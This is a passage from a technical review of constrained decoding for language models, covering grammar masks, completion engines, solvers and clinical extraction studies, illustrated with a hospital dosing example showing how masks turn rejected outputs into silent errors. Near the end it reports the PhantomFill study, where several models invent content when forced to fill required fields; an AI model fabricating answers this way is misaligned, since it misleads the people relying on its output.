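The draft changes the probabilities that the mask acts on. A model with "the answer is 14" in its context that must put the answer into JSON gives a high probability to the opening brace and to 14. The feasible mass therefore rises, and rescaling distorts the probabilities less.

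The table shows the percentage of answers that were both correct and valid:

| Model size (parameters) | School maths, mask only | School maths, with draft | MATH500, mask only | MATH500, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 billion | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 14 billion | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Some of the gain comes from writing more text. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the draft raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 only from 14.0% to 17.4%. Without that limit, the score rose from 15.0% to 38.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the draft increased the time for a batch of all 500 problems only from 1.6 to 1.8 minutes.

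In tests with four models, the second step turned a wrong draft into a correct answer at most 3.3% of the time. When the draft was correct, the final answer was wrong in 16 to 27% of cases. A hospital could catch some of these errors by using a simple program to compare the order with the draft. The program could flag a dose that changed from 50 micrograms to 50 mg, but not an error that was already in the draft.

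### Training the model for the grammar

GrammarRL trains a model on its own valid outputs, so this work is done during training instead of each time the model is used. Tuccio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that would describe something as a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. Greedy decoding picks "real", the most probable allowed word, and the model then produces "real disaster". After training, the model starts with "major", which leads to "major success".

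In one study, three Llama models translated English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), sorted scientific abstracts by subject, and found names in text. The 8-billion-parameter model's translation score rose from 0.611 to 0.754 and its name-finding score from 0.752 to 0.787, both on scales from 0 to 1. But the untrained model with beam search scored 0.857 on finding names.

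The training needs no correct answers from people, because the original model rates the outputs. Either of its two ratings can mislead when used alone. When training used only the rating for how well the input can be reconstructed, the 8-billion-parameter model's name-finding score fell to 0.597. Neither rating checks an output against the facts, so a mistake to which the original model assigns a high probability can still be rated highly. The model must also be retrained whenever the grammar changes, which would burden a hospital whose list of medicines changes often.

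### A proof that the right answer does not lose probability

In October 2026 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offered a proof that a mask doesn't harm accuracy under certain conditions. It has four premises:

1. The prompt is the same with and without the mask.
2. The reasoning before the answer is also the same, and the mask applies only to the answer.
3. The correct answer satisfies the constraint. A correct answer in a form that the constraint forbids counts as wrong in both cases.
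4. At every step, the mask allows at least one token to which the model gives a positive probability.

The rest follows from the formula for local masking, which never lowers the probability of an acceptable output. Under these premises the correct answer is acceptable, so its probability can't fall. It rises if the mask removes a token that the model might have written at some step in generating that answer, and otherwise stays the same.

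The proof concerns sampling, but a similar argument covers greedy decoding. If the model's most likely tokens form the correct answer, the mask removes none of them, and the output doesn't change.

The mathematics is sound, but its premises don't always hold. The first fails whenever a developer adds a schema to the prompt, and Lee's team found that most of the accuracy loss came from this change. The second fails when the model writes its reasoning in a JSON field, because the mask then affects the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. A constraint that excludes every good line of reasoning makes success impossible, and one that allows only good reasoning guarantees success. Real constraints allow some good and some bad reasoning, so theory can't predict their effect.

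The third premise fails when the constraint rules out the correct answer. Nguyen's team tested this on film reviews. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 83.4%, and the other three models also did worse. When the mask allowed the two requested labels, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

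Small changes in notation can also put a case outside the scope of the proof. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, changing the answer field for school mathematics from text to a whole number lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 45.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% with the whole-number field, compared with 73.2% for text in the main results. (The paper's own comparison uses 81.6% as the text score, but elsewhere it reports that figure for the 7-billion-parameter model.) A correct answer of 18 is written `"18"` under the text schema and `18` under the whole-number schema, and the proof doesn't compare these different token sequences.

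### Three types of constraint and eleven models

Nguyen's team divide constraints into three types. Format constraints fix only the structure, such as a JSON object with a text field. Validity constraints also limit the answer to values that are possible for the task, such as whole numbers from 0 to 999. Reasoning constraints control how the model reaches its answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

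The experiments used eleven open-weight models from four families. Ten solved the tasks, and the eleventh only extracted answers from their text. With the prompt and expected format held constant, applying format and validity constraints together maintained or improved accuracy in the main comparisons.

Validity constraints gave the steadier gains. The largest was on a task that asks for the last letters of four names, where a mask that required exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. Given "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model listed all four letters correctly but then wrote "oya", and the mask changed this to the correct answer, "oyaa". A format constraint alone had no effect on Llama3-8B's accuracy because almost all its answers already had the right format. For Qwen3.5-27B, the validity constraint added one percentage point.

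The results for reasoning constraints were mixed. On competition problems, the forced opening raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. The gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and the loss is somewhat larger than that variation. The experiment used only one opening phrase, so it is weak evidence about reasoning constraints in general.

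The choice of format affected accuracy far more than the mask did. On the four-name task, Llama3-8B was right 71.0% of the time when it reasoned freely before a masked answer, but only 2.0% of the time when it had to reason inside a JSON object, also with a mask. The proof covers only the effect of adding a mask to a given format, so it doesn't rule out losing accuracy by choosing a format that the model handles badly.

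### More correct answers and more silent errors

The proof puts a floor under the share of correct answers. A safety-critical system also needs a ceiling on silent errors, and the two can rise together. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct and valid, *r* the share that the software rejects and *s* the share that are valid but wrong. The three add up to 1. If a mask brings *r* down to zero and changes the other two shares to *a′* and *s′*, then:

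$$s' - s = r - (a' - a)$$

Silent errors therefore increase whenever accuracy rises by less than the share of outputs that the software used to reject. The proof guarantees only that *a′* is at least *a*, so in the worst case every rejected output becomes a silent error. The order with "mg" instead of "micrograms" was an error of this kind.

The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose a clinician dictates a thousand micrograms of vitamin B12. The model writes `1000` with probability 0.6 and the wrong dose `100` with probability 0.1. Otherwise it writes `1,000`, starting with the token `1`. JSON doesn't allow commas inside numbers, but a comma may follow a number to separate it from the next field. The mask therefore allows `1` and the comma, forbids `000`, and makes the model continue with the field "unit". These probabilities are invented:

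| Dose in the order | No mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 (right) | 60% | 60% |
| 100 (wrong) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 (wrong) | 0% | 30% |
| 1,000 (rejected) | 30% | 0% |

All four premises hold, and the right answer keeps its 60%. Silent errors rise from 10% to 40%.

Measurements by Nguyen's team show the same shift. The team reports accuracy and the share of outputs that a program could parse, and subtracting the first from the second gives the share of silent errors. The table lists the results, in percentages, for a harder version of the letter task with eight names, reasoning inside JSON and only a format constraint.

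| Model | Right, no mask | Rejected, no mask | Silent errors, no mask | Right, mask | Rejected, mask | Silent errors, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 0 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 40 | 19 | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 | 18 | 13 | 79 | 6 | 15 |

As the team reports, accuracy never fell. But with the mask, Llama3-8B went from producing no output a program could use to producing valid JSON every time, nearly all of it wrong. Without the mask, a developer would have noticed on the first day that this model doesn't work with this format. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by about 20 points and silent errors doubled. For the largest model, accuracy rose by 10 points and silent errors barely increased.

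The strict definition of a valid output exaggerates some of these differences. Nguyen's team rejected any output that had its JSON in a Markdown code block or an explanation before it. Many programs would remove this extra text and use the answer, so they would reject fewer of the outputs generated without a mask.

Lee's results support the same conclusion on a larger scale. Averaged over the open-weight models, formats and reasoning tests, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy, counted regardless of format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. At least 36.5% of the masked outputs must therefore have been valid and wrong. The exact share without the mask isn't known, but if valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be right, it was about 24%, compared with about 41% with the mask.

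Validity constraints can also hide errors by removing a sign of them. Before Nguyen's team required four letters, a three-letter answer showed that something had gone wrong, and a program could have caught it by counting letters. With the constraint, every answer has four letters, including the 29% that Llama3-8B still got wrong. A developer can keep this check by first letting the model write an answer of any length, recording whether the length is right, and then generating the constrained version. If the two versions of an order differ, a pharmacist can review it.

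## Enforcing types, values and other constraints on meaning

A mask can enforce a rule on form because software can check whether an unfinished text still has an acceptable ending. It can enforce a rule on meaning only if software can make the same check. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that ordinary compilers cannot do this. Compilers determine whether a whole program is well-formed, not whether a fragment can be completed into a well-formed program.

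Rules differ widely in how hard this check is:

| Kind of rule | Example | What the engine needs during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Listed value | The unit is "mg" or "mcg" | The list |
| Numeric range | The dose is between 25 and 100 | The digits that can still lead into the range |
| Agreement between fields | The maximum dose depends on the drug | The earlier values, and whether any value remains for the later fields |
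| Scope and types | A program uses only variables it has declared, and only in ways that fit their types | A growing list of names and types, and a search for possible endings |
| Agreement with a database | The patient number exists in the hospital's records | A current copy of the records |
| Truth | The clinician really said "fifty" | No check of the text can decide this |

To enforce a numeric range, the engine works out which numbers in the range begin with the digits generated so far. If doses are whole numbers from 25 to 100, the mask must allow `3` as the first digit because 30 to 39 begin with it, even though 3 itself is too small. After `1`, the only acceptable dose is 100.

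When fields have to agree, the order in which the model generates them matters. If the drug comes first, the engine can look up the drug's maximum dose and mask anything higher. If the dose comes first, the mask has to restrict the drug instead. After generating a dose of 80, the model could choose only drugs that allow 80, so the dose would influence which drug it chose.

A mask built from last night's patient list will block the number of a patient who arrived this morning. No mask can guarantee that the output is true, because it may allow both "50" and "15" to complete the same order when only one is correct.

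### Completion engines

Poesia, Polozov and colleagues (2022), in *Synchromesh*, proposed a general way to enforce such rules. It relies on a completion engine, a program that takes a partial text and returns a pattern for what may come next. The developer writes the engine in terms of the target language's own symbols, such as column names, and the software converts its answers into masks:

1. The software passes the engine the part of the text that consists of complete symbols.
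2. The engine returns a regular expression for the next symbol, based on the grammar and on data such as the database's list of columns.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, the software checks whether the unfinished rest of the text plus that token can begin a match. If the token completes a symbol, the software calls the engine again for the next one.
4. The model chooses among the tokens that pass.

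Suppose a table called User has the columns Name and DoB, and the model has written this query:

```
SELECT U.Name FROM User AS U WHERE U.
```

The engine has recorded that U stands for User, so it returns the pattern `Name|DoB`. To test a token, the software computes what Poesia and colleagues call a Brzozowski derivative, the set of strings that can complete what is already there:

$$u^{-1}S = \{\, v : uv \in S \,\}$$

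Here *S* is the set of strings that match the pattern, and *u* is the beginning of the symbol. The derivative for the token `Na` contains only "me", so the mask allows `Na`, but it forbids `Birth` because the derivative for that token is empty.

The engine must return a list of every symbol that a valid program could contain at that point, and it must be able to return a new list after any symbol on the previous one. These conditions still allow an empty list, which is a dead end, so the developer is responsible for avoiding dead ends.

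Some of these rules prevent silent errors. Vega-Lite, a language for describing charts, ignores data that doesn't fit the stated type, so a chart that treats product categories as dates comes out empty without an error message. The completion engine checks the values in the user's data and allows only types that fit them.

The results were mixed with the models of the time. Poesia and colleagues report the share of valid outputs and the share of correct ones, and the difference is the share that was valid but wrong. The table gives percentages for the constraint alone, without the paper's method for choosing examples:

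| Model and task | Right, free | Valid but wrong, free | Right, constrained | Valid but wrong, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, charts | 20 | 47 | 25 | 75 |
| Codex, charts | 39 | 48 | 40 | 59 |
| GPT-3, database queries | 28 | 21 | 35 | 38 |
| Codex, database queries | 56 | 17 | 61 | 24 |

Charts counted as correct only if they matched a reference exactly, so some of the "wrong" ones may have been acceptable. Queries had to return the right data to count as correct, and with these too, valid but wrong outputs increased more than correct ones. In one case, a user asked for a separate scatter plot for each country of origin. GPT-3 named a chart type that doesn't exist, "scatterplot", and the mask changed it to the valid type "point". The result was a single chart with the origins in different colours.

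Retrying without the constraint was less effective. Codex needed three unconstrained attempts per database query to match the constrained version's 85% rate of valid output. For charts and calendar programs, five unconstrained attempts produced a valid program less than 93% of the time, compared with at least 97% for one constrained attempt. The constraint added about 8% to GPT-3's generation time.

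The database engine also limits numbers to a few common values and those in the user's question, so the model can't copy a number from an example in its prompt. A hospital could similarly require every dose to appear in the dictation. That would block many invented doses, but also any correct dose that the model has to calculate from the patient's weight.

### Types in program code

A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and it determines which operations a program may apply to the value. In tests with the programming language TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues found that type errors made up 94% of compilation errors and syntax errors only 6%, so a mask for the grammar alone can prevent few of them. This unfinished function is one of their examples:

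```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. The model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax, but the compiler rejects the program. The continuation `.toString()` would work because it converts the number to text.

To find such continuations, the engine keeps track of all declared variables, their types and the type that the current position requires. It then searches for a chain of operations from the type it has to the type it needs:

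```
number  → .toString →  function that returns text  → () →  text
```

The search could go on forever, because some operations produce ever more complex types. The engine therefore skips most types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal. Mündler and colleagues prove that the engine is still sound, meaning that every fragment it allows has a well-typed ending. It is not complete, because it may reject a fragment whose only well-typed endings involve very complex types.

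Checking the whole vocabulary this way took more than five minutes on every task. The software instead draws and checks one token at a time until a token passes, like the uncorrected version of Lipkin's sampler. With Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Across six models, the median time per task rose by an average of 39% on one test set and 52% on the other.

When the models wrote functions from descriptions, the constraint reduced compilation errors by an average of 75% on one test set and 52% on the other. In 636 attempts by Gemma 2 2B, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 103 to 44, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 29.1% to 30.2%, or by about seven programs. About 52 of the 59 additional programs that compiled were therefore still wrong. Larger models did better over both test sets, with 17 of 26 additional programs passing for Gemma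 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B.

Developers more commonly send the compiler's error message back to the model and ask for a corrected program. This works better with the constraint. When Gemma 2 2B tried to repair 292 programs that didn't compile, 194 still didn't compile without the constraint and 103 with it. The constraint also raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.6% to 20.9%.

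Many of the remaining errors came from programs that a model never finished writing. In one case, the mask stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding operations, all of them well-typed, until it ran out of time or tokens.

According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), an engine that doesn't cover the whole language can also make generated code worse. Developers can extend the engine or fine-tune the model to suit it. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026), a student research project, similarly found that overly strict rules can make a model much worse at following the user's intent.

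### Logical rules and a search for the goal

A programming language fixes its type rules in advance, but other constraints, such as which actions are possible, depend on the current situation. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) expresses these constraints in an Answer Set Grammar, a context-free grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules.

Their introductory example is the set of strings with some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. No context-free grammar can describe this set, so the grammar part allows any number of each letter, and the attached conditions count each letter and reject the string if the counts differ. After `aab`, the mask allows only another "b", because a "c" would leave the b's one short.

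The conditions can also refer to background facts. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a robot hand must rearrange coloured blocks. The facts describe the starting position, and one condition requires the hand to be empty before it picks up a block. The software keeps every partial reading of the text that fits the grammar. For each candidate token, a logic solver checks whether at least one reading can continue without breaking a condition.

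A plan can follow all these rules and still be useless, for example if the hand keeps picking up the same block and putting it down again. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore combine the mask with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many plans:

1. The software follows the choices that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for choices it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches an unexplored point, it adds the tokens that the mask allows, usually between 1 and 15.
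3. The model completes the plan from there, under the mask.
4. The software scores the plan by its distance from the goal and uses the score to update its estimates for the earlier choices.

They tested the parts separately on 50 puzzles with two Llama models. "Valid" means that the hand could carry out the plan, and "solved" that the plan also reached the goal. All figures are percentages:

| Method | 1B model, valid | 1B model, solved | 70B model, valid | 70B model, solved |
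|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| One attempt with the mask | 100 | 6 | 100 | 40 |
| Best of many free attempts | 6 | 6 | 66 | 66 |
| Best of many attempts with the mask | 100 | 56 | 100 | 90 |
| Mask and tree search | 100 | 76 | 100 | 98 |

With the mask alone, all of the small model's plans became executable, but 94% missed the goal. Most of the improvement came from combining the mask with a program that recognises a solution. Such a program can be written for a puzzle because the goal is part of the task. A hospital has no such program, since software can't measure how far an order is from what the clinician meant.

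The larger model with the full method solved 96.8% of 600 puzzles, close to the 98.5% of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Checking the conditions took about 36 seconds per puzzle, and in the worst case this time grows exponentially. An expert in logic programming also has to write the rules. *ChopChop* presents a programmable framework for properties such as type safety, which is meant to make such engines easier to build. *AGDecode* (2026) applies attribute grammars, which also attach extra information to grammar rules, to safety constraints.

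### Solvers for arithmetic across fields

Rules that involve sums or comparisons between several numbers call for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. LeJIT, described in *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2025), runs one alongside a small GPT-2 model that reconstructs missing measurements from a computer network.

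In their example, the model has to estimate the incoming traffic in each of five milliseconds. The total is known to be 100, the connection can carry at most 60 per millisecond, and a congestion signal implies that at least one value was 30 or more:

$$0 \le I_t \le 60, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{4} I_t = 100, \qquad \max_t I_t \ge 30$$

Without constraints, the model wrote 20, 15, 25, 70 and 8. The fourth value was above the limit, and the total was 138. With LeJIT, the solver restricts the options for each value before the model writes it. The first three values added up to 60, which left 40 for the last two. The fourth value could be from 0 to 10 or from 30 to 40, because anything in between would have left both remaining values below 30. The model chose 39, so the last value had to be 1.

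A program could instead repair the finished list, but many lists satisfy the rules, and the solver doesn't measure how likely each one is. Hè and Apostolaki point out that choosing the valid list closest to the original doesn't solve this, because numerical closeness often means little in network data. Repair can also fail. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes a system that keeps the model's invalid output if a few rounds of correction don't fix it.

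On about 30,000 measurements and 716 rules, unconstrained generation took 1.2 hours and had a violation rate of 18%. Retrying until every rule held and using LeJIT both reduced the rate to zero, but retrying took more than two days and LeJIT took five hours. When LeJIT enforced only four handwritten rules, the rate was still 7%.

LeJIT's estimates were also more accurate than those from retrying. Retrying amounts to exact conditioning, so Hè and Apostolaki's claim that it distorts the model's learned probabilities can't explain the difference. The model's own probabilities may have been poor for this task.

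The 716 rules came from the data. The 2026 system, NetNomos, searches past measurements for rules that always held and has a language model discard those that look like coincidences. This saves a lot of manual work, but a rule that has always held may still be accidental. If no patient in a hospital's records ever received more than 80 micrograms of a drug, the system could learn 80 as the maximum, and a mask would then block a higher dose even for a patient who needs it.

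### How a maximum turns 500 into 50

Some rules are easy to enforce but dangerous to put in a mask. Suppose the schema for the hospital order sets a maximum dose of 100, and the model is about to write 500, one digit per token:

| Dose so far | Model's most probable next token | Mask | Dose after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `5` | allowed | 5 |
| 5 | `0` | allowed | 50 |
| 50 | `0` | forbidden, because 500 is above 100 | 50 |

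The model was about to write a dose of 500, but after `50` the mask only allows it to end the number, so the order is for 50. The mask is sound and complete, and the order matches the schema, yet this plausible dose may be wrong by a factor of ten. A validator would have rejected 500 and raised an alarm, but the mask gives nobody any sign that the model was about to write it.

Whether 50 is right depends on why the model was about to write 500:

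| What happened | With the mask | With a validator |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician wants 500 for an unusual case | A tenfold underdose | A pharmacist checks and can approve 500 |
| The clinician said 50, and the model misheard | The right dose, by luck | A pharmacist checks and corrects it to 50 |
| The clinician was thinking of a different drug | The wrong drug at a plausible dose | A pharmacist checks and may notice the mix-up |

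The third case is the most worrying, because the excessive dose was the only sign of the mistake.

A minimum can cause even larger errors. If the dose must be a whole number from 25 to 100 and the clinician dictates 15, the model starts with `1`. The mask then forbids `5`, because the only allowed dose that begins with 1 is 100. The model has to output 100, which is almost seven times the dictated dose.

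The result also depends on the model's vocabulary. If `500` is a single token, the mask blocks it at the start, and the model picks its next most probable number, which might be 100 or 5. A hospital that switches models could therefore get different doses from the same schema and dictation.

LeJIT's network example has the same weakness. The rules allow 7 as the fourth value, so a model generating 70 could write `7` and then be unable to add the `0`. The last two values would then be 7 and 33, which satisfy all three rules but are much further from the model's original estimate than 39 and 1.

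### Preventing or reporting a violation

Developers should therefore decide for each field whether the software should prevent a violation or report it. Prevention makes sense if the violation is only a notation error and the values still allowed include the right answer. Reporting is better if the violation may indicate a mistake elsewhere, or if the rule might be wrong for this case.

| Rule in the hospital order | Better choice | Reason |
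|---|---|---|
| Brackets, quotation marks and field names | Prevent | An error here reveals nothing about the treatment |
| The dose is a number | Prevent, but test how the model writes large numbers | The mask can cut `1,000` down to 1 |
| The unit is on the list | Accept common spellings and convert them | A forced choice can turn micrograms into milligrams |
| The drug is on the hospital's list | Report | A forced choice can select a different drug |
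| The dose is within the usual range | Report | An unusual dose may be a mistake or a deliberate exception |

Even a simple list of allowed values for the drug field can force the model to name the wrong drug. Suppose the list contains hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, but not hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. If the clinician dictates hydralazine and the model starts with `hydr`, the mask may leave hydroxyzine as the only allowed completion. An extra option such as "not_listed" helps only if the model chooses it before it starts to write a name.

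To report a violation, the developer leaves the rule out of the mask and checks it after generation. The schema for the order would accept any number as the dose, and a separate program would compare it with the maximum for that drug. If the dose is too high, the program should hold the order for a pharmacist. Automatically asking the model for a new order could hide the problem as a mask does, because the model may produce 50 on the second attempt.

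If the receiving software accepts only doses within the range, the developer can first let the model write the order without the mask, and apply the mask only if that order fails the check. Mündler and colleagues used this approach in their experiments because their engine covers only part of TypeScript. If the developer applies the mask, the pharmacist should see both the original order and the masked one.

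An engine can also record the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows. If the model gives the third digit of 500 a probability of 0.97 and the end of the number 0.03, and the mask blocks the third digit, the feasible mass is 0.03. A low value inside a dose or a drug name is a good reason to hold the order, whereas a low value at an opening brace is usually harmless. This signal misses errors to which the model assigns high probability. If the model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it may write 50 with a probability close to 1, and neither the mask nor the range check will block it.

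## Valid but wrong outputs in medicine and industrial control

A hospital or factory that uses constrained decoding needs to know both how often the output is valid and how often its content is correct. Many published studies report only one of these rates. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores validity and correctness separately and notes that earlier work reported only validity. Some clinical studies report only correctness.

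The number of content errors also depends on how a study compares values. In that paper, 10 of 23 apparent content errors disappeared once the comparison ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation, so that "TechCorp Inc." matched "TechCorp Inc". This method would be dangerous for doses, since removing the decimal point makes "5.0" equal to "50".

### Clinical findings, orders and scans

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find clinical information in case reports and sort it into categories such as drugs, tests and symptoms. The researchers gave nine open-weight models 433 sentences averaging about 30 items each. XGrammar enforced a JSON list in which every label had to be one of 109 categories. The mask ensures every finished list matches this schema, so the only incomplete outputs were those that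 reached the token limit. The table shows results for five of the models before any training on the task. An item counts as correct if its label is right and its wording at least partly matches the reference.

| Model | Lists that were complete and valid | Listed items that were correct | Reference items that the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 99% | 43% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 46% | 23% |
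| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 51% | 18% |
| Med42-70B | 100% | 34% | 9% |
| LLM-jp-4-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

LLM-jp-4-32B normally reasons before it answers, and the mask prevented this. When the model reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the answer, it did slightly better than with no mask. An earlier trial had failed because JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between symbols, and the model filled its output with them until it reached the token limit for 334 of the 433 sentences.

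Without a mask, MedGemma-27B used labels outside the list 218 times. The mask eliminated these errors, which a simple program could have detected, but the share of correct items fell from 45% to 43%. Training on 1,672 similar sentences helped far more than the mask. The eight larger models then found 86 to 91% of the items without any constraint.

Medication orders are closer to the hospital example. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to extract orders for medicines, tests, scans and follow-up visits from doctor–patient conversations. The test set had 100 conversations with 255 orders. The winning team used GPT-4 with detailed instructions and decoding constrained to JSON. It scored 81.8% for finding the right orders, a measure that falls with both missed and invented orders. It scored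 66.8% for the order's description and 29.5% for the reason. The overview gives no rate of valid output, and it cannot show whether the constraint helped, because the teams used different models and prompts. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reasoning step, came within 0.1 points of the winner's average.

Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, had five models choose the right scan for 100 radiology requests. Each answer had to specify CT or MRI, the body regions, the timing of any contrast agent, and the urgency. The study reports how often all four were right but not how often the output was valid:

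| Model | All four right, free text | All four right, strict schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 41% |
| MedGemma-27B | 31% | 34% |

For comparison, a third-year resident got 80% right and a first-year resident 19%. The researchers enforced the schema with a grammar only for the three open-weight models. They used the other two through web interfaces, so the large changes in those models' results probably come from asking for the format. *ExtractBench* found a similar drop in GPT-5's pass rate when extracting data from credit agreements, from 86.9% to 70.0% in OpenAI's structured-output mode.

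The total can hide changes in individual fields. With the grammar, gpt-oss-120b chose the right contrast timing less often (72% of cases, down from 86%) but the right urgency more often (61%, up from 51%). The grammar should ensure that all constrained outputs of the open-weight models match the schema. If it did, 59 to 66% of those outputs were valid but wrong in at least one field.

Narrower tasks give much better results. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B extracted eleven values from pathology reports with over 97% accuracy. *Who labels best?* found that language models with a fixed schema matched or outperformed a rule-based program on CT reports for blood clots in the lungs. Those reports all followed one template, which makes the right value easier to find.

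The records that a model replaces also contain silent errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's answers with a hospital's cancer research database and found a match in 83.8% of cases. A further check showed that the database was wrong in about 7.5% of cases, so some of the model's answers that didn't match may have been correct.

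### Which errors remain

*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) counts errors by type for a system that converts clinical notes into FHIR, a standard format for health records. The system combines a schema mask with a program that checks the result and requests repairs. In 20 notes, its developers found 42 errors:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed item | 17 |
| Code too general or too specific | 12 |
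| Wrong relation between items | 8 |
| Schema violation left after repair | 3 |
| Invented item | 2 |

All but three of these errors matched the schema. The proportions are only a rough guide because the sample is small and the software could substitute a simpler local program when the language model was unavailable.

Omissions are hard to notice because a list with missing items is still valid. Software can also turn a visible failure into an omission. When Han's team limited their trained models to 900 tokens, 19% of the lists were cut off. The evaluation software kept the complete items and closed the brackets, which made the lists valid. For Llama-3.3-70B, the sentences whose outputs reached the limit contained 87% of all the items it missed. The team recorded which outputs had reached the limit, but a system that only repairs the JSON would lose this information.

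Wrong choices from a list are common in clinical coding, where hospitals assign each diagnosis a standard code. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a system that rejects every code missing from the official codebook. This guarantees that the codes exist, but not that the patient has the condition. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives two examples of errors that a mask built from the codebook would allow, because the codes are real. One model coded pain in the left knee as pain in the right knee, and another error coded an ordinary haemoglobin result as diabetes.

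Giving the model a short list of suitable codes prevents most invalid codes, even without a mask. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose from codes that a search engine had found. Invalid codes almost disappeared for most models, yet only ten models scored above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong codes.

A model can also attach a correct finding to the wrong person. After training, Med42-70B found 92% of the conditions labelled as the patient's, but only 41% of those labelled as someone else's. If it recorded a mother's diabetes as the patient's, the output would still be valid, because the schema allows both labels.

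Models can invent values even when the schema allows an empty field. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic breast cancer reports. In 21 of 864 cases, the model reported a field that was absent from the report, typically because the text was vague. In *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models*, some models tried to infer the size of the prostate.

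The balance between inventing and omitting depends on the model and the field. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* covers test results that guide breast cancer treatment. Only 56 to 60% of GPT-4o mini's extractions for the protein HER2 were right, while GPT-5 nano found 62% of the results for the oestrogen receptor. A hospital that looked at a single accuracy figure could easily miss this difference.

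Wrong units can be hard to notice in an average score. The medical-order competition compared descriptions by the words they shared. One of its reference orders is "lasix 40 milligrams a day", for a drug that removes excess fluid. If a model wrote "micrograms" instead, four of the five words would still match. The order would count as found and score 80% for its description, even though the dose would be a thousand times too low. The overview does not count wrong units separately. A hospital should therefore compare drug, dose and unit as separate fields and treat any difference as an error.

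### Forms without room for "not stated"

Suppose a clinician dictates "fentanyl, fifty" and leaves out the unit. Free-text output could note that the unit is missing. If the schema allows only "mg" and "mcg", the mask forces the model to choose one, and the order looks the same as if the clinician had stated the unit. Forced answers like this also occur when a form requires a diagnosis date that the notes don't contain, or when a model can't determine how urgent a scan is but must choose among "routine", "urgent" and "immediate".

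Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested forced answers with 13 models. The models received a social media post with the number of likes and replies, but no text from the replies, and had to describe the public reaction. Any description was therefore an invention. In one version they answered in free text. In another they filled in a JSON form with required fields for the mood, the main themes and a typical reaction. A third version of the form also offered "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value for each field. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained invented content, mostly from 40 trials per cell:

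| Model | Free text | Required fields | Fields with an option to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 100 | 60 |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100 | 100 | 92–100 |

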